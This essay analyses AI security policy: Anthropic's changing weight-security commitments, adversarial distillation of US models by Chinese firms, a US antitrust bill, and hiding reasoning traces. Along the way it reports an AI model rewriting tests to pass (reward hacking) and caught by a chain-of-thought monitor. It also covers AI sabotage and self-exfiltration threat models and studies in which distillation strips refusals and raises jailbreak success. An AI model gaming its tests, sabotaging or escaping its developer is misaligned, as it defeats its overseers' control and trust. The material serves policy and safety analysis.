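Anthropic publishes successive versions of its safety policy with a changelog, so outsiders can see how its security commitments have changed. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make weapons of mass destruction had to meet the "ASL-3 Security Standard". The standard covered threats from criminal hackers, terrorist organisations, corporate spies and employees. It excluded both state programmes that specifically targeted Anthropic and about ten other groups with state-level resources. Anthropic expected to need roughly 5–10% of its employees for security and related work.

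That version, which took effect on 14 May 2025, also narrowed the range of employees the standard protected against. According to Anthropic's update log, the policy had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". It now excluded every "sophisticated" insider, which the policy defines as anyone who has standing access to systems that process the weights, or who can request temporary access. Anthropic therefore stopped promising protection against the employees best placed to steal the weights, whereas RAND's SL3 is meant to withstand insiders with significant access.

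Anthropic still had defences against these insiders. Its safeguards report of the same month described its protections against non-state thieves. These included limits on how fast data could leave its systems and a rule that two people must authorise certain actions, both of which also hinder insiders. The change was in the level of protection that outsiders could hold the company to.

The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives the reasons for the exclusion. For weapons, Anthropic was worried about large numbers of people using an unguarded model. It thought a universal jailbreak, which gets past a model's safeguards on almost any request, was more likely to cause this than theft by one of the few employees capable of it. For automated AI research, it thought the main danger was an AI system sabotaging the company from within. The first reason is incomplete,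 because a single employee who posted the weights online would give an unguarded model to everyone with the hardware to run it. The exclusion makes sense only if such a leak is very unlikely, and the changelog doesn't estimate how likely it is.

Critics have also questioned whether Anthropic met the promises that remained. The post *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* points out that "corporate espionage teams" would include any such teams at Google, Microsoft and Amazon. This argument concerns what the policy requires and is not evidence of a theft.

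Anthropic made a larger change on 24 February 2026 with its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*. Earlier versions had committed the company to adequate safeguards regardless of what its rivals did. The new policy separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it recommended for the whole industry. In the July 2026 version, Anthropic recommends industry-wide security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" for two kinds of model: those that could replace world-leading specialists in developing new biological or chemical weapons, and those that could automate the work of top research teams. For the first kind, Anthropic itself plans protections at least as strong as ASL-3, applied to more uses. For the second, it plans ambitious security research but does not commit to a RAND level.

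Anthropic's main reason was competition. It argued that if one developer paused to improve its safeguards while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The company also cited RAND's view that the highest security level, SL5, was out of reach, but RAND described SL4 only as costly and slow to build. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, considers honesty about constraints better than commitments a company won't keep, but warns that other developers may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

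The later versions kept this division. In the October 2026 edition of its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic aims to complete "a strong majority" of a list of security improvements by July 2027. Yet it thinks AI could automate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027, and its own recommendations call for about SL4 once AI can do that. It has built prototypes of isolated working environments, mainly to measure how much they would reduce productivity, and has given matching physical security a lower priority. In May it doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, but by October it planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. Anthropic acknowledges in the policy that safety goals like these can be "at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial priorities".

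Two other developers had already made their commitments partly dependent on rivals. Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework also used RAND's scale. It recommended SL2 for models that could give serious help with weapons and SL4 for models that could fully automate AI research, but said that adoption might depend on whether other developers took similar steps. OpenAI's April 2025 framework required strong security for highly capable models but did not tie it to a RAND level. It allowed OpenAI to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

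### What each level is worth, and to whom

The gap between a company's private loss and the external harm probably widens from one security level to the next.

SL1 and SL2 are cheap, and they also protect customer data and keep the service running, so a company would want them even if its model were harmless. SL3 adds protection against industrial spies and dishonest employees, the thieves most likely to help a competitor, so a company still has a strong commercial reason to pay for it. The same measures also protect the public by guarding against theft by terrorist organisations.

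At SL4, the thief is usually a state. It might pass the weights to a domestic company, which would cost the developer sales, or quietly use them for cyberattacks, which could cost the developer very little. Protection also becomes much more burdensome at this level, because it slows research and lets rivals get ahead.

An example with invented figures shows why this last cost matters. Moving to SL4 costs a company $150 million directly and cuts the chance of theft by 10 percentage points. A theft would cost the company $2 billion and everyone else $20 billion. If the company slows down alone, it also loses $1 billion in sales to rivals.

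| | Company acts alone | All rivals act together |
|---|---|---|
| Private loss avoided | $200 million | $200 million |
| Direct cost | –$150 million | –$150 million |
| Sales lost to rivals | –$1 billion | $0 |
| Net result for the company | –$950 million | +$50 million |

Everyone else avoids $2 billion of expected harm in either case. A company acting alone would refuse SL4 even if a government paid the whole direct cost, but it would accept a rule that also bound its rivals. This supports Anthropic's complaint about competition and strengthens the case for a common legal standard. The calculation leaves out the public benefits lost when research slows, and a foreign rival outside the rule would still take some sales.

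A company cannot reach SL5 on its own, however much it spends. Governments that want a model protected to that level will have to provide some of the expertise and staff vetting.

The two motives also differ on which thieves to guard against. Anthropic writes that developers bound by a credible safety regime would not need to treat one another as threats to their weights. That follows if the only aim is to prevent catastrophe, because a rival with equally good safeguards adds little danger. A company protecting its property would still want to keep that rival out. The 2025 standard covered corporate spies but excluded states that specifically targeted Anthropic, which is the priority we would expect from a commercial motive. But corporate spies are also cheaper to stop, and Anthropic expected further tests to confirm that the model would add little to what such states could already do, which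 could also explain the choice.

The case for secrecy is weaker for know-how than for dangerous weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that the spread of general improvements usually hurts the company that made them, but that its overall effect on society is disputed. A better training method might help hospitals as well as weapons programmes, so the external harm from a leak could be close to zero, or even negative if other people gain from it. Clear exceptions include cheap techniques that would let a small group add dangerous abilities to an open-weight model. A company that puts all its methods under ISL4 is probably protecting its market lead more than public safety.

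### Fewer people who can notice a problem

Security measures can also make it harder for a company to recognize safety problems. Suppose one team changes how it rewards a model during training, and the model learns to hide its mistakes. Another team sees odd test results. Someone has to know about both the reward change and the test results to connect them, and strict limits on sharing information between teams mean that few people do.

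Protecting weights conflicts with safety research much less than protecting know-how does. RAND's experts disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights, and some insisted on a number in the low tens. But a safety researcher can run many experiments through an interface that prevents copying, so a company can restrict access to the file without ending the research. There is no similar compromise for know-how, because a researcher has to understand a training method to judge whether it is dangerous.

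Insider-threat programmes can also make safety problems harder to notice and report. Monitoring software may fail to distinguish an employee who collects documents to report a safety problem from one who is preparing to steal them. Travel limits and publication reviews reduce contact with outside experts who might recognise a problem. RAND's framework partly addresses this by including whistleblower protection from ISL2 upwards. Anthropic lets staff report breaches of its policy anonymously, promises to protect them from retaliation, and does not use non-disparagement agreements to stop them raising safety concerns in public. These measures only help people who have seen evidence of a problem.

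In July 2026, Anthropic stopped requiring that every employee with regular clearance receive the unredacted versions of its Risk Reports, its regular assessments of the dangers of its models. Version 3.4 of its policy requires only that at least 200 employees receive them, while the others get a lightly redacted version. Anthropic explained that, as the company grew, it needed to restrict access to some sensitive information more tightly. Two hundred readers are still a substantial check, and Anthropic relies on them to object if the public version leaves out too much. But the policy has no rule for choosing them, so managers could select people who are unlikely to object.

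The main reply to these worries is that stolen weights escape oversight altogether and the developer can never be sure of recovering every copy, whereas a company can later relax internal compartments that prove too strict. On this view, it is reasonable to accept some loss of internal scrutiny to keep a dangerous model where it can be scrutinized at all.

This reply is strong when the main danger is an outside thief, but weaker when the danger comes from the model or the company's own decisions, because securing the weights does not reveal either problem. Anthropic relied on this distinction to explain why it narrowed its standard in 2025, saying it expected the main risk from automated research to be sabotage by AI systems inside the company. Some insider controls also help against the model itself. *Closing the AI Security Gap* warns that a model in internal use might try to copy itself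 out of the company's systems, and limits on outgoing data would hinder a model as much as a human thief. Compartments can also limit how much an AI system can sabotage.

Monitoring could make up for some of the lost human scrutiny. Anthropic wants to have central records of all its critical AI development work by January 2027, with AI systems searching them for worrying behaviour by people and models. Such a system could connect facts that are kept separate for security. Its value for oversight depends on who controls the search, because managers could use it to find leaks while ignoring evidence of their own mistakes. Anthropic recommends that developers of the most capable models have controls that bind even the chief executive.

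Another remedy is to give a few trusted reviewers access to every compartment. They would be attractive targets for spies, but a company could vet and watch a small group closely. At ISL5, even this would need an exception to the rule against belonging to more than one top compartment.

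## Distillation as a safety problem

Securing a model's weights does not prevent distillation, because a rival needs only the model's answers, which any customer can buy. Developers used to treat adversarial distillation mainly as a breach of their terms of service. In 2026 American companies, and then the US government, began to describe it as a danger to the public. How far they are right depends largely on what a student model does and does not learn from its teacher.

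### How a student learns from a teacher

The rival chooses a large set of prompts that exercise the skill it wants, sends them to the teacher and stores each answer. It then trains the student to make those answers more likely. *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (2026) describes this as fine-tuning on data that the teacher generated. In its simplest form, training adjusts the student's weights, θ, to make this quantity as small as possible:

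L(θ) = −(1/N) · Σᵢ log S(yᵢ | xᵢ; θ)

N is the number of stored exchanges, xᵢ is a prompt, yᵢ is the teacher's answer to it, and S is the probability that the student would give the same answer. An exchange adds about 2.3 to the sum if that probability is 10%, and about 0.1 if it is 90%. In practice, the calculation runs token by token, or roughly word by word, through each answer.

A developer distilling its own model can also train the student to match the teacher's internal activations or the probabilities the teacher gave to words it didn't choose. According to the Frontier Model Forum, adversarial distillers usually have only the outputs. They can still use the teacher in other ways, for instance to grade the student's attempts or write practice problems. The student then learns by reinforcement learning, which rewards good results, so it doesn't have to copy anyone's wording.

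Safeguards can get lost because the teacher enters the formula only through the answers yᵢ. If nobody asks the teacher for help with a weapon, the stored data contain no refusals, and nothing in L rewards the student for refusing. Other safeguards can't pass to the student at all because they are outside the model, such as filters that screen conversations, staff who review suspicious accounts and the power to ban a customer.

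The skills a student can gain through distillation are limited too. How much it learns depends partly on how many answers the rival can collect and how much computing power the rival has for training. *AI Distillation Attacks*, a memo from IAPS, a policy institute that favours sanctions against distillers, acknowledges that a teacher's outputs can interact unpredictably with the student's earlier training and don't always improve the student. It adds that distillation may not help with reinforcement learning, one of the main ways of improving models.

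In 2025 researchers found that a student could pick up a teacher's hidden traits from training data unrelated to those traits, an effect they called subliminal learning. This kind of transfer seems to depend heavily on the student's base, the pretrained model it starts from. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) distilled models that concealed a secret behaviour, and the students were much more likely than their teachers to admit to it when asked. That gain largely disappeared when student and teacher had different bases. A rival company's student normally has a different base from the teacher, so I would not expect it to pick up the teacher's caution this way.

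### How a breach of contract became a security issue

On 23 February 2026, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of generating over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of these, Moonshot AI for over 3.4 million, and DeepSeek, the best known of the three, for over 150,000, or about 1%. The companies mostly sought Claude's skills in coding, using software tools and carrying out long tasks. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, and the accounts came through resellers. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

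Anthropic devoted little of the post to the accusation of breaking terms of service. It stressed that the copies were unlikely to keep safeguards against uses such as bioweapons and cyberattacks, and that foreign governments could use them for military purposes. It also cited the campaigns to defend US export controls on advanced chips, a policy it had long supported. It argued that if Chinese progress came partly from copying, that progress didn't show that the controls had failed. The Frontier Model Forum published its brief on adversarial distillation the same day.

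Other American companies made similar claims that month. In a letter to a House of Representatives committee on China, OpenAI described "ongoing attempts by DeepSeek to distill frontier models" from OpenAI and other US companies (Defense One, 2026). Google reported an attack that involved 100,000 queries to its Gemini model, according to Lawfare.

In a memorandum on 23 April, Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, accused foreign entities, mostly in China, of copying American models on an industrial scale (Digital Policy Alert, *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum*). He said copying could strip out security protocols, as well as mechanisms meant to keep a model ideologically neutral and truthful. He promised that the administration would share information with companies, help them coordinate, work with them on best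 practices and explore ways to hold the copiers accountable. Lawfare found these measures underwhelming. PC Gamer reported that China's embassy called the accusations "pure slander".

The dispute sharpened after Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model on 16 July and US officials accused the company of distilling Anthropic's Fable. In *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, translated by CSET, China's Commerce Ministry said the accusations lacked evidence and amounted to a double standard, since many American companies had distilled Chinese models. It also argued that Chinese models came out too soon after American ones for copying to explain them, and that some Chinese models already led the world.

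On 8 September 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI issued a joint cybersecurity advisory on Chinese distillation. The agencies added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the three companies Anthropic had named, and called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy. They said the Chinese government was likely aware of the campaigns, a weaker claim than saying it directed them.

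The advisory's executive summary describes the harm as a threat to American technological leadership. The NSA's own announcement, reproduced in Intelligence Community News' *NSA, FBI, and CISA warn of China-based AI distillation campaigns*, puts more weight on security. It warns that better Chinese models would improve China's military and its ability to launch cyberattacks.

The next day, China's Commerce Ministry called the claims groundless, described distillation as "a common practice" worldwide and accused the US of seeking a monopoly in AI. It threatened "resolute countermeasures" if the US used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies (Associated Press, 2026).

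The advisory is the most detailed official account, but its dates are inconsistent. Its list of models that DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025 includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 that September, long after R1 came out in January. DeepSeek later updated both R1 and V3, so the agencies may have meant those versions and given the wrong period. Even so, the list can't explain how the original R1 got its abilities.

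### The argument in four steps

The case for treating distillation as a safety problem has four steps:

1. Distillation gives the student dangerous abilities that it would otherwise have lacked or gained later.
2. The student doesn't acquire the teacher's safeguards.
3. The student reaches people whom the teacher's developer would have refused or watched.
4. Some of them use it to cause serious harm that they couldn't have caused without it.

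A company can suffer a large loss from the first step alone. The public is in danger only if the fourth also holds.

### How much distillation contributes

Outsiders can't easily tell how much distillation has helped the accused companies. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* argues for sanctions but concedes that the gain is hard to measure from outside and probably varies by skill and company. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, written after the April memorandum, says the public record did not yet show how central distillation was to any particular company's work. The advisory later called distillation the core of the companies' strategy, citing the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. That effort shows how much the companies wanted the data, which is some evidence of its value, but not what their models would have been like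 without it.

The size of a campaign is also a poor guide. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges are few compared with the text used to pretrain a model, but fine-tuning needs much less. In January 2025 DeepSeek reported that fine-tuning small open-weight models on about 800,000 examples made with its own models had made them much better at mathematics. By that standard, 150,000 well-chosen exchanges could teach a useful skill, and MiniMax's 13 million could teach many. However, those small models had a lot to learn, and a student that is already close to its teacher has less to gain.

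Some people infer distillation's effect from the gap between American and Chinese models. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* reports that Chris Meserole, who heads the Frontier Model Forum, testified that distillation had helped cut American models' lead over foreign ones from 12–18 months to 4–6 months. The UK's AI Security Institute found that the gap between closed-weight and open-weight models on cyber skills shrank less, from 6–10 months in 2025 to 4–7 months in mid-2026. The article that argues for sanctions puts the average Chinese lag since 2023 at about seven months. These estimates measure different things, and none separates distillation from other ways of catching up. Chinese companies also do their own research, read published work and, according to US officials, train on smuggled chips.

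The White House has argued both that distilled copies are a serious threat and that they are not very good. Its memorandum said they don't fully match the originals but perform comparably on selected benchmarks. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) quotes Kratsios warning that companies building on "such fragile foundations" should have little confidence in their models. Both claims could be true, since a model can be unreliable at most tasks and still dangerous at one. But a high benchmark score doesn't show whether a student model has gained the skill to do serious harm.

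Distillation has probably sped up some Chinese companies, but how much is uncertain. The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced in April, would require the US government to find out. The government would also have to assess who carried out the distillation campaigns and publish a list of those responsible, and the bill would permit sanctions.

### Whether students inherit refusals

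The Forum's brief claims that student models learn little of their teachers' safety training, but it doesn't describe an experiment to support this. Several research groups have tested related claims on small models.

The most direct test is *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs* (2025), which trained a version of Meta's Llama 3 on harmless answers from Meditron, a medical model, then gave both models 50 harmful medical prompts. Meditron failed to refuse 14% of them, compared with 94% for the model trained on its answers.

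*Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) reports that distillation intended to make student models safer made them easier to jailbreak, apart from small improvements in some languages. The researchers trained the students on answers from OpenAI's o1-mini, which itself resisted almost all jailbreaks.

| Student | Teacher | Unsafe rate: teacher | Student before | Student after |
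|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Meditron 7B | 14% | 78% | 94% |
| Gemma 2 2B | o1-mini | 3.1% | 5.0% | 21.6% |
| Llama 3 8B (Instruct) | o1-mini | 3.1% | 12.5% | 13.9% |

The first row shows how often a model failed to refuse harmful prompts, and the other two show how often jailbreaks succeeded, so the rates are comparable only within a row. When the researchers repeated the Gemma experiment with different random seeds, the rate after training averaged 19.7%, so the rise did not depend on a single seed.

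The medical result is less severe than it looks, because the student already failed to refuse 78% of the prompts before distillation. Training changed its behaviour on about eight of the 50 prompts. On a second measure, the supposedly safe teacher, Meditron, did worse than the untrained Llama the researchers started from. An automatic classifier found violations in 66% of Meditron's answers and 46% of Llama's.

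*Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) found the same kind of damage across several model families. Students trained on harmless tasks became more useful but also more willing to comply with harmful requests. The fixed text that surrounds each request during training made the problem worse. The experiments used only general instructions, so they don't show whether training on code, mathematics or reasoning, the skills the Chinese companies reportedly wanted most, would cause the same damage.

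Other researchers have deliberately transferred refusals from teacher to student. *SafeSteer* (2026) describes a teacher adjusted to refuse nearly everything, including harmless requests. Its students picked up safety features without becoming unhelpful. In *ThinkSafe* (2026), one student's safety improved by 25.3% when it trained on another model's data, but its reasoning got worse.

Together, the experiments suggest that a student doesn't reliably inherit its teacher's refusals, and that training on harmless answers can weaken the refusals it already had. But a company that wants its student to refuse can train it to do so.

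These results also do not show that copying without permission caused the refusals to weaken. Fine-tuning on harmless text can weaken a model's refusals whether a person or a model wrote it. To show that distillation is the cause, a researcher would need to train the same student model on equally harmless human writing and find that its refusals weakened less.

The safety of a finished product therefore depends on what its developer does after copying. In autumn 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that, under a common jailbreaking method, DeepSeek's most secure model responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested. That's a large gap, even allowing for the US government's interest in the result. It is consistent with the claim that the safeguards were lost in copying, but equally consistent with DeepSeek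 having spent so little on safeguards that they would have been weak anyway.

### The sceptics' strongest case

Even if a student model inherited every refusal, users could cheaply fine-tune the refusals away once its developer published the weights. The Just Security article on antitrust accepts this, although it supports action against distillation. A capable open-weight model is therefore almost equally unguarded whether its developer distilled it, licensed it or built it from scratch.

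The safeguards missing from distilled models don't matter much for military use either. Anthropic warns that authoritarian governments could use these models for surveillance and cyberattacks, but a government working with the company that trains a model can have it built without refusals, whether or not the company uses distillation. Distillation helps such a government by making the model more capable.

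If the sceptics are right about this, the second step adds little to the safety argument in the cases that worry people most. It still supports the argument somewhat when a student model is available only through its developer's own service, because ordinary users can't fine-tune away whatever refusals it has. Even then, the developer could add its own filters.

A stronger version of the safety argument is that distillation leaves defenders less time to repair software. Suppose, using invented figures, that open-weight models would take nine months to match a closed-weight model's hacking skill without distillation, but only six with it. Defenders would then lose three months. This argument doesn't depend on any claim about inherited refusals. It explains why a developer might reasonably restrict a new model to trusted partners at first, and why distillation could undermine that restriction.

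If safety were the only concern, companies would guard a few dangerous abilities closely and care much less about who was copying the rest. A three-month lead matters a great deal when the ability is finding flaws in software that runs hospitals and power grids, and hardly at all when it is writing advertisements. An American company that published an equally capable model would erase the same lead, with or without anyone's permission.

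CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models* notes that the American companies face lawsuits over their own training data. This exposes them to a charge of hypocrisy, which weakens their claim to have been wronged but doesn't affect whether a copied model is dangerous.

### Where the copies go, and what they can do

The claim that copies spread has better support than the rest. The accused companies often publish their weights, which anyone can download and keep. One analysis cited in *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* found that other Chinese developers use open-weight releases and published designs to adopt what a few companies have extracted. Restrictions on the original copiers can't easily reach these later users.

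China's military also appears to use some of the models. The article arguing for sanctions cites research that found dozens of Chinese military procurement contracts for systems built on DeepSeek. The contracts show demand for DeepSeek's models, but not that this demand depended on abilities taken from American models. The military could have used whatever Chinese model was available.

The spread of AI models also has benefits. China's Commerce Ministry said that nearly 200 American startups had urged their government not to cut off access to Chinese open-weight models. The ministry has an interest in saying so, but the models are cheap and people clearly want them.

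The last step has the least evidence. Neither Anthropic's disclosure nor the Forum's brief describes an actual attack that used a distilled model. Both argue from what the copied skills would allow. The advisory's list of what DeepSeek extracted includes legal work, question answering, and creative and occupational writing. These are commercially valuable, but it's hard to see how most would help anyone cause mass harm.

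Coding is the serious exception, because a model that can find and fix flaws in a large program can also find flaws to attack. Anthropic said that all three companies sought coding or related skills. Reasoning about chemistry and biology could matter in the same way, according to the Forum's brief. Waiting for a documented attack would be foolish for these skills, because the first one could do great harm and investigators might never learn which model the attackers used.

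The argument is strong for models that have strong skills in hacking or biology and whose weights become public, but weak for most of the losses the companies describe. The term "distillation attacks" covers both, so a company can present the loss of ordinary sales as a danger to the public.

### What this does to safety work

Anthropic says it is investing heavily in defences against distillation. It has built several classifiers that look for distillation in customer traffic, and tools for spotting large numbers of accounts acting together. It shares technical signs of distillation with other AI companies, cloud providers and the authorities, and is working on ways to make outputs less useful for training. The disclosure gives no budget or staff numbers, so we can't tell whether this work took people away from other safety problems.

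Some of the work on detecting distillation should also help against misuse. A criminal group may also open many false accounts through resellers, and a company that can link those accounts can close them together. But the two tasks need different detectors. Distillation shows up as a pattern across many thousands of ordinary-looking requests. A classifier that is excellent at detecting that pattern could completely miss someone seeking help with a biological weapon, who might need only one conversation and would be identifiable by its content.

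Defences against distillation can also hinder outside researchers. Anthropic tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and startups because distillers had often exploited these routes. Academics use some of the same routes to study models. A researcher who sends thousands of similar prompts to measure how often a model refuses could look like a distiller.

The September advisory adds to this problem by recommending that companies subtly change their answers to suspected distillers. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains that the company wouldn't tell those customers, since a distiller who knew could work around the change. Safety researchers and outside evaluators would be told. But a company can only tell the researchers it recognises. An evaluator it mistook for a distiller would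 unknowingly test a weakened model, and might report that the model was less dangerous than it is. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* raises a similar worry about ordinary customers, who couldn't tell that they were getting worse answers.

The Frontier Model Forum's agenda has also shifted. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded it in 2023 to work on the safety of the most capable models. By April 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using it to share information about distillation that broke their terms of service, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026). Bloomberg called this a rare collaboration between rivals.

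Meserole testified that antitrust law, which restricts cooperation between competitors, had made members cautious even about discussing how to identify distillation. They had not discussed how to counter it. No startups are members, and neither is SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company.

A body founded for safety may have good reasons to work on distillation. Its members hold different pieces of the evidence, and a distiller banned by one can move to another. Rivals also find it easier to cooperate on a problem that costs all of them money, and that cooperation might extend to problems that don't. But staff and meeting time are limited, and distillation could crowd out other safety work because it harms the members who fund the Forum. I know of no public record showing how the Forum divides its time.

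### An antitrust bill with a wider reach

Fear of antitrust law also limits cooperation on biological weapons, cyberattacks and keeping control of AI systems. On 23 July 2026 Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks, along with Representatives Bob Latta and George Whitesides, introduced a bill to address all of these together. The text of the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) lists six kinds of risk on which companies could cooperate:

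- theft, distillation, weaponisation or development of AI by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran, or by entities they own, control or direct, in ways that seriously threaten national security
- substantial help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapons
- serious disruption of critical infrastructure
- a substantial loss of people's ability to oversee, control or shut down an AI system
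- AI that improves itself in ways likely to cause any of the above
- vulnerability to unauthorised access that could lead to any of the above, or that benefits one of those four countries or an entity it owns, controls or directs

The bill would let companies exchange information and help one another with these risks. They could also agree to delay or limit a model if they first gave the Justice Department written notice. The bill doesn't permit price-fixing or dividing up a market. If sued, companies would have to prove they had acted in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of dealing with a listed risk.

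The last item on the list goes further than the first, which covers distillation only when it poses a significant threat to national security. The last item doesn't require such a threat when unauthorised access benefits a listed country or an entity it controls. The bill defines unauthorised access to include systematic querying meant to copy a model's capabilities. Companies could therefore cooperate against a Chinese state-owned company even if it was only copying an advertising tool.

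It is less clear whether either item applies to private Chinese companies. The advisory says the Chinese government was likely aware of the distillation campaigns, but awareness is not the same as ownership, control or direction. American developers would need stronger evidence to rely on either item, although they could still use the item on weapons if the copied skill was dangerous enough.

Under the bill's "exclusive purpose" test, no more than an insubstantial part of an action may serve other purposes. Companies that share data about a distiller protect both national security and their own sales. A court might treat protecting sales as a side effect or as a substantial purpose. Companies can't know which in advance, so cautious lawyers may still hesitate over the cooperation that the sponsors advertised. An agreement to delay a dangerous model might be easier to defend, since it would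 usually cost the companies money.

Supporters say the bill's main benefit would be legal clarity. *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* says that narrow information-sharing against distillation would probably be lawful already, but that checking each case slows companies down. Its author works for the Law Reform Institute, which advised the bill's sponsors. The Justice Department could ask a court to stop any cooperation that broke antitrust law and was likely to increase the listed risks overall. This is a useful protection if companies use safety as a pretext.

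The sponsors emphasized distillation in their announcement, Office of Sen. Adam Schiff's *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026), whose headline includes "Combat AI Distillation" and groups the rest under "Other Attacks". Supporters include Google and Encode AI, an AI safety advocacy group, according to Office of Sen. Adam Schiff's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (2026). A commercial problem may have helped a safety measure gain support. An exemption for agreements to slow down a dangerous model would probably attract less industry support on its own, although for most catastrophic risks it matters more than the distillation exemption.

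The bill had made little progress by the end of July. AIP's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026* (2026), an entry in a tracker of science legislation, records only its introduction in the House, and AIP records the same for the Senate. If Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

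## Hiding a model's reasoning from users and researchers

Distillers want a model's reasoning traces as well as its answers. The answer to a mathematics problem gives a student model only the result, while the trace also contains the steps, wrong turns and corrections. Anthropic says Moonshot tried to extract and reconstruct Claude's traces in one of the campaigns that Anthropic disclosed in February 2026.

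A model's reasoning traces also help people check it. Before cheating on a task, a model often writes out its plan in plain English, where a reader can spot it more easily than in thousands of lines of code. When a company hides these traces from rivals, outside researchers usually lose access to them too.

### OpenAI's decision to hide traces

On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released an early version of o1, a model it had trained to write a long reasoning trace before each answer. Users saw only a model-written summary of the trace. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) cites "user experience, competitive advantage, and the option to pursue the chain of thought monitoring" as factors in this decision, but doesn't say how much each counted. OpenAI acknowledged that hiding traces had disadvantages and tried to make up for some of them by teaching the model to repeat useful ideas from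 the trace in its answer.

User experience alone would justify very little hiding. Raw traces can be very long. *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models* (Willison, 2024) reports that OpenAI advised developers to allow about 25,000 tokens for them. Most people would rather read a summary, but some want the full text, and a company could show the summary first and the rest on request. DeepSeek showed R1's traces to everyone, and the feature was hugely popular according to *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent*, an essay in favor of more disclosure.

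Willison, a software developer, disliked paying for text that customers couldn't inspect. He took "competitive advantage" to mean stopping rivals from training on the reasoning traces. That motive would justify hiding traces from anyone who might train on them or leak them, including academics. It applies equally to traces about advertising copy and virology, and is strongest for the newest and most capable models, which outsiders have the most reason to check.

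OpenAI thought a reasoning trace would be useful for monitoring only if the company didn't train the model to follow its policies in the trace. But an unrestricted trace may contain material that no company wants to show customers, such as dangerous details that the final answer leaves out. That is a good reason to keep raw traces from the general public, but a poor one to keep them from vetted safety researchers. Companies could still show the public a cleaned-up version, and OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) suggests using a separate model to summarise or clean up the trace for users without changing the original.

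The commercial motive is therefore the main obstacle to showing researchers a model's reasoning. A researcher might also publish embarrassing excerpts, and the company might respond by training the model to write more presentable traces. But a company can probably resist that pressure more easily than pressure from millions of complaining customers.

Other developers later hid more of their models' reasoning too. Anthropic showed the full traces of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then switched to summaries with its Claude 4 models. Anthropic's *Extended thinking* told customers to contact sales in the "rare cases" where they needed the full text. AWS's guide to the same feature, also titled *Extended thinking*, says summaries keep the benefits of reasoning "while preventing misuse", which could cover both weapons and distillation. By July 2026, some of Anthropic's models could return reasoning with no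 readable text, for the same price.

Google also replaced the raw reasoning traces of its Gemini models. According to VentureBeat's *Google's Gemini transparency cut leaves enterprise developers debugging blind*, developers had used the traces to find where the reasoning behind a wrong answer failed, and users on Google's forum called the change a "massive regression".

### How much traces help a monitor

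OpenAI's March 2025 study looked at reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in training by exploiting a flaw in the task. The researchers gave a reasoning model unfinished programs and told it to make all the tests pass. The model could do this honestly by completing the program, or it could cheat, for example by changing the tests so that they pass whatever the program does. GPT-4o, an older model without o1-style reasoning, monitored the model and flagged suspected cheating.

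The monitor was far more effective when it could read the trace as well as the model's actions, catching nearly everything that an actions-only monitor caught and a good deal more. During training, the model found two cheats that worked in almost every environment, and OpenAI's staff fixed the underlying bugs after noticing each cheat. The choice of GPT-4o as the monitor matters because people may have to oversee very capable models with weaker ones that they trust more.

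OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) tested this more widely that December, with 13 evaluations covering 24 environments. Some evaluations added a hint to a question and tested whether the monitor could tell that the hint had changed the answer. Others used problems with only a few valid solutions and tested whether the monitor could identify which one the model had followed. In a third group, the monitor had to predict a measurable property of the result, such as whether the model had cheated.

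OpenAI charts the results with a score called G-mean², which multiplies two rates:

score = (share of real cases the monitor flags) × (share of innocent cases it leaves alone)

A monitor that flags 90% of real cases and leaves 80% of innocent ones alone scores 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. One that flags everything scores zero, because it leaves no innocent case alone.

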